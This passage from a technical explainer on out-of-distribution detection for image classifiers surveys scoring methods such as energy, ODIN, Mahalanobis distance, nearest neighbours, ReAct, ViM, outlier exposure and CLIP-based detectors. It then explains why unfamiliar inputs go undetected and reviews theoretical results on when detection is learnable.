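This is the logarithm of the denominator of the softmax. Its negative is the energy, a term from physics, so familiar pictures should have low energy. The scores for the two pictures are 4.07 and 10.07. The sum always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\ln K$, so the two scores are close whenever one class dominates. They are also linked to MSP by

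$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, and the subtraction cancels most of that difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a photographed house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Replacing MSP with the energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%, but raised its average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC worsened slightly, from 0.919 to 0.910. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 is computed only at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, whereas AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

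The largest logit and the energy score can both be used without extra data or tuning. Liu and colleagues argue that training on log loss pushes down the energy of training pictures. However, adding 6 to every logit of a picture leaves its log loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly fix the level of the logits. Familiar pictures tend to have higher logits, but this is mostly an empirical regularity and varies between networks.

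### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The method keeps the softmax but changes its inputs by using a very high temperature and slightly altering the image.

The temperature $T$ divides the logits just as in calibration, but its typical value is 1,000, whereas calibration usually needs a value near 1 or 2. At this temperature every class gets almost the same probability, so the probabilities are useless as confidences. Detection uses only the ranking of pictures, which for very large $T$ depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

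Suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and −3 for truck, while an unfamiliar picture has logits of 4, 1 and 0. The MSP is higher for the unfamiliar picture, at 0.94 against 0.73, because the dog looks rather like a cat. The average gap between the top logit and the others is 4 for the dog and 3.5 for the unfamiliar picture, so a high temperature reverses the order. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where the logits of the other classes tended to be more spread out on familiar pictures because some classes resemble the correct one more than others do.

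ODIN's second step shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is the largest softmax probability at temperature $T$, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives its sensitivity to each pixel. The detector then uses $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as its score. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar pictures, so the shift widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar pictures.

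ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer feeds many later ones) trained on CIFAR-10, with pieces cut from ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar inputs. The improvement was much smaller when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. For a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84% to 81%.

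These results also rely on 1,000 pictures from each OOD dataset, which Liang and colleagues set aside to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. They report that it seems to matter little which OOD pictures are used for this. Someone who does not know what will turn up after deployment has no such sample, so *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for $\varepsilon$ to use no OOD data. ODIN also takes longer to run because it computes a gradient and puts each picture through the network twice.

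### Distance from the class means

The logits contain only part of the information in the features. A feature that does not help separate the classes has little effect on the logits, but it might still show that a picture is unusual. Several detectors therefore measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary in each direction. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of picture $x$. From the labelled training pictures, the engineer computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the features in each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class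 mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two features vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that differs from its class mean by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is ordinary. The same difference in the second feature gives $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$, so the picture looks unfamiliar.

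The formula assumes that the features in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. If so, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax. Lee and colleagues reasoned from this that a softmax classifier might have Gaussian features. This does not follow, since other distributions can also lead to a softmax. However, Lee and colleagues found some support for the idea when they assigned each picture to the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as using the network's own classification layer.

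They also shift the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and compute a distance at many layers of the network, then take a weighted sum with weights fitted on validation examples. The table shows what each addition contributes for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs.

| Score | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5 |
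| With shifted pixels | 7.7 |
| With several layers | 8.6 |
| With both | 3.6 |

The distance alone improved on MSP but was much worse than ODIN, so the method's success here depended heavily on the additions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that researchers have since moved to using only the last layer of features, which makes the method rely entirely on the Gaussian assumption.

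Müller and Hein investigated why this simpler version works well for some networks and badly for others. They compared two transformers on NINCO, a collection of pictures of unfamiliar objects, screened to remove any that show an ImageNet class. SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58%, while a Vision Transformer with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy had about half that.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\|\phi(x)\|$. In a Gaussian distribution with a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors in a class have about the same length. The lengths of SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more, both within and between classes. Pictures with short feature vectors scored as familiar whatever they showed, because a short vector is never very far from the class means. Single-colour pictures often produce short vectors, so the detector could accept a blank image as familiar.

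Their solution is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

The means, the covariance and the scores of new pictures are all computed from $\hat{\phi}$, so only the direction of the feature vector affects the result. For SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The change did not help three of the networks, two of which already had feature vectors of fairly even length. With SwinV2-B, the detector had wrongly accepted simple artificial images in 10 of 17 tests, and after the change it did so in none.

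An earlier modification, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training pictures regardless of class. It subtracts the distance to this overall distribution from the distance to the nearest class, so features that are unusual for every class count for less. It averaged 41.8% over the same 44 networks, or 38.9% with normalised features.

All of these versions need the features and labels of the training pictures, but only to compute the means and covariance. The engineer can do this once and store the results.

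### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption, having found that the features of their networks failed a statistical test for it. Their detector stores the normalised features of every training picture. For a new picture, it sorts the training pictures by distance and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

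$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\bigl\|\hat{\phi}(x) - \hat{\phi}(x_{(k)})\bigr\|$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training picture. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. With $k = 1$, a single boat that had slipped into the training set could make other boats look familiar. With $k = 50$, it would take dozens.

The method assumes only that familiar pictures have many training pictures close by. It needs no labels, but it has to store the features of the whole training set and search through them each time it checks a new picture. Sun and colleagues note that modern software does this search in milliseconds, even with billions of stored pictures.

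On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the better method varied by dataset. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). A different training loss, which draws pictures of the same class together in feature space, reduced the nearest-neighbour average to 11%, but using it requires retraining the network.

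The advantage of nearest neighbours over the Mahalanobis distance may have come partly from normalising the features. On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein measured average FPR95s of 79% for the original Mahalanobis distance, 77% for nearest neighbours and 73% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance.

### Clipping unusually strong features

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) looked at individual features in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. On familiar pictures, the features had similar average strengths. On OOD pictures, the averages varied much more, and a few features were far stronger than normal. One such feature can raise a logit enough to make the picture look familiar.

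ReAct caps every feature at a limit $c$ before the classification layer uses it:

$$\bar{\phi}_i(x) = \min(\phi_i(x),\, c)$$

The engineer then computes logits from the capped features and applies another score, usually the energy. Suppose the waterbird logit is the sum of three features and the limit is 1. A duck with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) has a logit of 2.6 before and after capping. The logit for a boat with features (0.2, 0.1, 6) drops from 6.3 to 1.3.

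Sun and colleagues set the limit so that 90% of feature values on ID images fall below it. Capping features at this limit reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58% to 31%. It also reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original features. Setting the limit at the 65th percentile instead raised FPR95 to 75%, well above the 58% without a cap. They chose the percentile by testing on images of random noise, so the method needs ID images to set the limit and some artificial OOD images for tuning.

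ReAct's effect depends on the network. Over the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, adding ReAct to the energy score improved average FPR95 only from 53% to 51%. On another, more accurate 50-layer ResNet, it worsened FPR95 from 96% to 99%.

### Adding a virtual class

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines features and logits in one score. The features of training pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in the rest. The engineer finds the main directions with principal component analysis and splits each new feature vector into a part along them and a remainder $r(x)$. A large remainder means the picture has a combination of features rarely seen in training.

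ViM turns the length of the remainder into the logit of an extra class, which stands for "none of the above":

$$z_0 = \alpha\,\|r(x)\|$$

The constant $\alpha$ makes this logit as large, on average over training pictures, as the largest ordinary logit. The score is the share of softmax probability left for the real classes:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

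With ordinary logits of (10, 7, 6), a virtual logit of 8 gives a score of 0.89 and a virtual logit of 14 gives 0.02. A picture therefore counts as familiar only if its ordinary logits are high enough to outweigh any unusual features. The method needs the features of training pictures but not their labels. Its average FPR95 in Müller and Hein's comparison was 41.9%, much better than the energy score and about the same as the original Mahalanobis distance.

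### Training on outliers

All the scores so far take the trained network as it is. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, instead trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of other pictures. The training loss has one term for labelled ID pictures and one for outliers $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

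Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. If the bird classifier gives a picture of a boat a probability of 0.97 for waterbird and 0.03 for landbird, the second term is 1.77. If it gives each class 0.5, the term is 0.69, its minimum. After training, the engineer uses MSP as usual.

Researchers train a network to make low-confidence predictions on many kinds of outlier in the hope that it will also do so on kinds it has never seen. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the same idea appeared in a neighbouring field as "background modelling".

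Liu and colleagues also designed a version for the energy score. It replaces the second term with penalties on ID pictures that score below a level $a$ and on outliers that score above a lower level $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\max(0,\, a - S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[\max(0,\, S_{\text{energy}}(x') - b)^2\bigr]$$

This directly trains the level of the logits, which the log loss alone does not determine. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, after every picture that also appears in CIFAR was removed.

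| Average FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Energy score, ordinary training | 33.0 | 73.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Training with energy penalties | 3.3 | 47.6 |

Accuracy on CIFAR hardly changed. The gains are larger than those from changing the score alone, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because these networks were also trained on a very broad sample of other pictures. The benefit could be much smaller with a narrower set of outliers, or with OOD inputs unlike any of them.

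### Disagreement between networks

Deep ensembles, which kept confidence closer to accuracy under corruption in the 2019 comparison, can also detect OOD inputs. The simplest way is to average the networks' probabilities and apply MSP to the result. But the average doesn't show whether the networks agree. In the earlier example, the three networks gave 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, which average 0.70. The average would be the same if all three gave 0.70, as they might for a bird in fog.

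A disagreement score separates these cases. With $M$ networks, let $p^{(m)}$ be the probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ their average and $H$ the entropy. The disagreement is

$$D(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

and the detector rejects pictures for which it is high. The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the uncertainty that the networks have individually. In both cases above, the first term is 0.61. When the networks agree, the second is also 0.61, so the disagreement is zero. When they give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the second term is 0.36 and the disagreement is 0.25.

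This difference measures epistemic uncertainty, and Li and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that try to improve OOD detection by representing this uncertainty. The score needs no extra data, but it misses unfamiliar pictures on which all the networks make the same mistake.

### Comparing pictures with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with text. They turn each picture or phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching pictures and phrases similar. Such a model can classify birds without any labelled bird pictures, by comparing a new picture with the phrases "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".

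Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, write the main detectors of this kind in a common form. Let $h(x)$ be the picture's embedding and $t$ the embedding of a label, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is

$$a(x,t) = \exp\bigl(h(x)^\top t/\tau\bigr)$$

with $\tau = 0.01$, so small differences in the product $h(x)^\top t$ have a large effect. The score known as MCM applies the softmax to these similarities and takes the largest probability, exactly as MSP does with logits. It needs only the class names.

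Suppose the product for a picture of a boat on a lake is 0.22 with "waterbird" and 0.18 with "landbird". Neither label is a good match, but MCM gives 0.98 because it measures only how much better one fits than the other. Softmax loses the same information when it gives logits of (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) the same probabilities.

NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, words for things outside the classes. With class names $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and negative labels $\hat{t}_1, \dots, \hat{t}_M$, the score is the share of similarity that goes to the class names:

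$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{k} a(x,t_k)}{\sum_{k} a(x,t_k) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat{t}_m)}$$

If "boat" is on the list and its product with the picture is 0.28, the score falls to about 0.002. "Boat" serves as an alternative to the two birds, much like ViM's virtual class, except that it comes from language.

NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the class names. A later method, EOE, uses a language model to generate categories that someone might confuse with the classes. The choice matters because, for a bird classifier, a list of the least similar words could include "boat" and "bicycle" but leave out "bat", which looks more like a bird than either.

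These detectors need pictures of the classes only to set a threshold, but they rely on a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They also treat a picture as familiar if it matches the name of a class. A painting of a duck matches the word "waterbird" well and would probably pass, even if a classifier had been trained only on photographs. These detectors are therefore better suited to finding new classes than to finding changes in how the known classes look.

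## Why unfamiliar inputs go undetected

A post-hoc detector can flag an input only if it changes the network's logits or features in a way that affects the detector's score. Some inputs far from the training data make the network more confident, and some new classes produce the same features as a familiar class.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most image networks of the 2010s use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

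A simple example is a two-class model with one input number $x$ and logits $(2x, 0)$, trained only on data between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the logits are (2, 0) and the confidence is 0.88. At $x = 10$, far outside the training data, the logits are (20, 0) and the confidence is within about two billionths of 1. In the training data, a larger $x$ made the first class more likely, and the model extends that trend.

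In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for nearly every ReLU network, scaling up almost any input drives the confidence towards 1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps widening, so the confidence approaches 1.

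The theorem requires that the network be piecewise linear, that its inputs be unbounded, and that no two classes have identical coefficients within a region. If two classes did, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart there. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this last condition. The phrase "almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate.

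With a higher temperature, the model still becomes confident far from the training data, only at a greater distance. At a temperature of 1,000, the model above reaches a confidence of 0.88 at $x = 1{,}000$ instead of $x = 1$. The energy score also fails here. It rises from 2.1 at $x = 1$ to 20 at $x = 10$, which wrongly marks the distant input as more familiar. A detector that measured distance from the training data could still flag that input.

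Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, each ordinarily trained network still classified at least 98.7% of the images with more than 95% confidence. A camera would rarely produce such images, so the experiment is better evidence that these inputs exist than that they are common.

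An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids high confidence far from the training data. Its logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues consider a similar guarantee for modern networks an important open problem.

They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence as much as possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 pictures, which show new classes in a similar style, so the training lowered confidence far from the data but not on unfamiliar pictures close to it.

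Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theory to uncertainty scores, including those that use several networks. They let one input feature grow without limit, as might happen with a faulty measurement in a patient's record, and proved that four scores settle at fixed values: the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the entropy of the average prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the disagreement between networks. The proof assumes that, in the region each network ends up in, every logit depends on every input feature.

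Suppose an ensemble has three networks, and each one's predicted probability for some class approaches 1 as the feature grows. If all three predict the same class, their disagreement falls to zero, the score that marks an input as most familiar. If one predicts a different class, the disagreement settles at 0.64. The outcome depends on how the networks extrapolate, and moving the input further away does not change it. Ulmer and Cinà accept that a diverse ensemble could in theory flag such inputs. On a synthetic dataset, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

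### Features the classifier never needed

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that, as in the boat example, training does not require a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes from everything else. Their argument also applies to ordinary photographs.

An 18-layer ResNet trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from vehicles using features that dogs share, such as fur, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. People can tell the dogs from the cats in the original pictures, but the network's features had lost most of the difference.

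This test is unusually hard because the classifier has only three classes, whereas one with many animal classes would have to learn finer distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore looked at four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar pictures came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside those classes), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

For each network and collection, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. Unlike an ordinary detector, it is trained on labelled examples of both. On the harder collections, it still could not cleanly separate new pictures of the two kinds. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. That claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier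 might find differences that a linear one misses, but the oracle's AUROC is a reasonable estimate of how well the features distinguish the two kinds.

Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle because they lack information about which features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, including many in which the two kinds of picture look alike. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to choose a smaller set of directions, the method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

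The best directions differed between collections. For one vision transformer, 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD pictures but worsened it for Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and virtual-logit matching (ViM) are also meant to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, but they use only familiar pictures to do so. On the vision transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

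### Doubt about the label

Scores based on logits have the same problems, because the network computes its logits from the same features. These scores also measure only uncertainty about the label, which is high for the familiar bird in fog and can be low for the unfamiliar boat.

Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, so several labels could be correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and confirmed that networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar pictures. The logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6 when only these photographs were compared with ImageNet-OOD. A detector with a strict threshold would therefore reject many pictures just because they contain more than one object.

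A detector can also mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it classified them as trucks, with almost exactly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. For networks trained on ImageNet, every logit-based score performed close to chance at detecting striped textures.

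Across 14 networks and the three collections of unfamiliar pictures, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy all averaged above 60%, so all four detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

A test on text gave an even worse figure, though it is less clear that the detector failed. The language model BART had learned from varied texts to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR95 was at least 95% for every score, no better than accepting pairs at random. But these pairs have the same three labels, so the model may well have classified many of them correctly, and rejecting them might have made the system less useful.

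### Larger models, ensembles and an extra class

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, which should make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on pictures from across the internet. Detection improved slowly with scale. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network's oracle had an AUROC below 0.95. The best of six detectors always scored below the oracle, and choosing directions using the unfamiliar pictures closed much of that gap.

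Another option is to combine scores, in case features and logits fail on different inputs. Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis distance, after putting both on the same scale, helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections.

Ensembles and related methods are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, we could be sure which classifier is best for those two classes, but it could still be given a picture of a boat, and epistemic uncertainty would be too low to flag it.

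In one experiment, a layer separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a trained ResNet. The layer had a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As the training set grew, this range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a layer with fixed weights. The result may not carry over fully to deep ensembles. A large dataset can determine the weights of a single linear layer, but whole networks trained from different random starts can agree on every familiar picture and still disagree about an unfamiliar one, such as a boat.

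The most direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. The classifier had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, which was not enough to identify every other kind of object as "other".

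### Training for uncertainty can reduce accuracy

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability when shown pictures from a large separate collection, has a different drawback. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits.

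They then tested both networks under covariate shift, using pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. These pictures still belong to the ten classes, so a network should ideally classify them correctly. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on them by over 10%.

This is a plausible side effect of the training. A blurred car and a photograph of a fence both differ from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. A network that has learned to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when shown the fence may do the same for the blurred car, and then small differences in probability determine which class ranks first.

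Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but accuracy hardly changed in the earlier energy-score experiments with outliers. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the outliers and the training method. Losses on other kinds of pictures are easy to overlook because many detection studies report accuracy only on ordinary test pictures.

Generalising to unfamiliar inputs conflicts with detecting them. Designers try to make a classifier's output insensitive to harmless changes, so that a duck gets the same probabilities in the corner of a picture as in the centre. Convolutional layers and training on altered pictures both encourage this. But if the output stays the same, it can't be used to detect the change. Someone therefore has to decide, for each kind of change, whether the system should handle it or flag it. A hospital that buys a new scanner would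 usually prefer a classifier that reads the new scans correctly to one that rejects them all.

### Why density models do not settle the matter

A density model learns $p(x)$, how likely the familiar distribution is to produce each picture. It does not use class labels, so its training does not limit it to the features that separate classes. Rejecting pictures with a low density therefore seems like an obvious way to catch unfamiliar inputs.

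Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using a generative model's density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes the density exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference corresponds to a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher for the house numbers.

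The same thing happened when the researchers trained the model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. Two other kinds of density model also gave higher densities to the unfamiliar pictures. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues used the averages and variances of the pixel values to explain the result for a simplified version of Glow. Pixel values vary less in house-number pictures than in CIFAR-10 pictures, so the house-number pictures lie near the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high.

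A better density model would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution with its mean shifted to 2. Suppose the density model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The correct model has $\mu = 0$, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of 0.855. As $\mu$ decreases towards minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data increasingly badly, but the AUROC rises towards 0.921.

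The correct density does worse because it treats both tails alike. An input of −2 has a lower density than an input of 1.5, so the detector rejects it first. But the unfamiliar inputs lie on the right, so −2 is almost certainly familiar. The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} = e^{2x-2}$$

The ratio is about 0.002 at −2 and 2.7 at 1.5. A very negative $\mu$ works well only because it ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio.

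In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled method, where others had treated them as a patch for density models. But computing the ratio requires a distribution for the unfamiliar inputs, or a stand-in for one. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead of 2, the ranking that gave an AUROC of 0.921 would give 0.079. We cannot tell from familiar data alone which mean to expect.

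Density also depends on how finely the model divides its inputs. In another example from Li and colleagues, the familiar pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns breeds will therefore assign much lower density to every dog than to every cat, although this difference is irrelevant to detecting other animals.

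Some researchers instead ask whether an input is typical, meaning that it lies where most of the probability is. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 55 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. A test based on distance from the centre would therefore reject the central point, but a test based on the average of a point's coordinates would accept it. The result depends on which property researchers choose to test.

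Li and colleagues found the same tension in real data. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model of a network's features. When they gradually replaced its fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fit the features of familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model trained to generate ImageNet pictures did badly at detecting images from Textures, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on any.

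### When detection is learnable

These failures raise the question of whether any method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied algorithms that train only on familiar data. They considered a set of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for the set if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error in every situation. For any chosen closeness, the same number of examples must be enough in every situation.

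Out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned in every situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a familiar bird species and a new one are equally likely to produce a particular blurred picture. The detector should accept the picture if 1% of inputs are new species, and reject it if 90% are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

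AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which removes this obstacle. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, even when AUROC is the measure, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every situation. The two normal distributions show why, since unfamiliar inputs centred on 2 and on −2 require opposite rankings.

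Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is not always learnable for detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary networks of a fixed size. A finite training set will miss many rare kinds of familiar picture, and nothing in it shows which of the missing kinds are familiar. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are more than $10^{7000}$ possible small colour pictures, so this offers little reassurance in practice.

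The positive results require further restrictions. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can be close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

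Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by letting the number of training examples needed vary from one situation to another. Detection still isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, even with no limit on the detector's complexity, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it is learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. The detector can then accept only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Sufficiently smooth densities can replace the minimum distance.

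The rule is close to nearest-neighbour detection, so the theorem helps explain why that method often works. It also shows that the method needs a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in whatever space the detector uses to measure distance. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the network's features had no such gap.

### Where detectors still help

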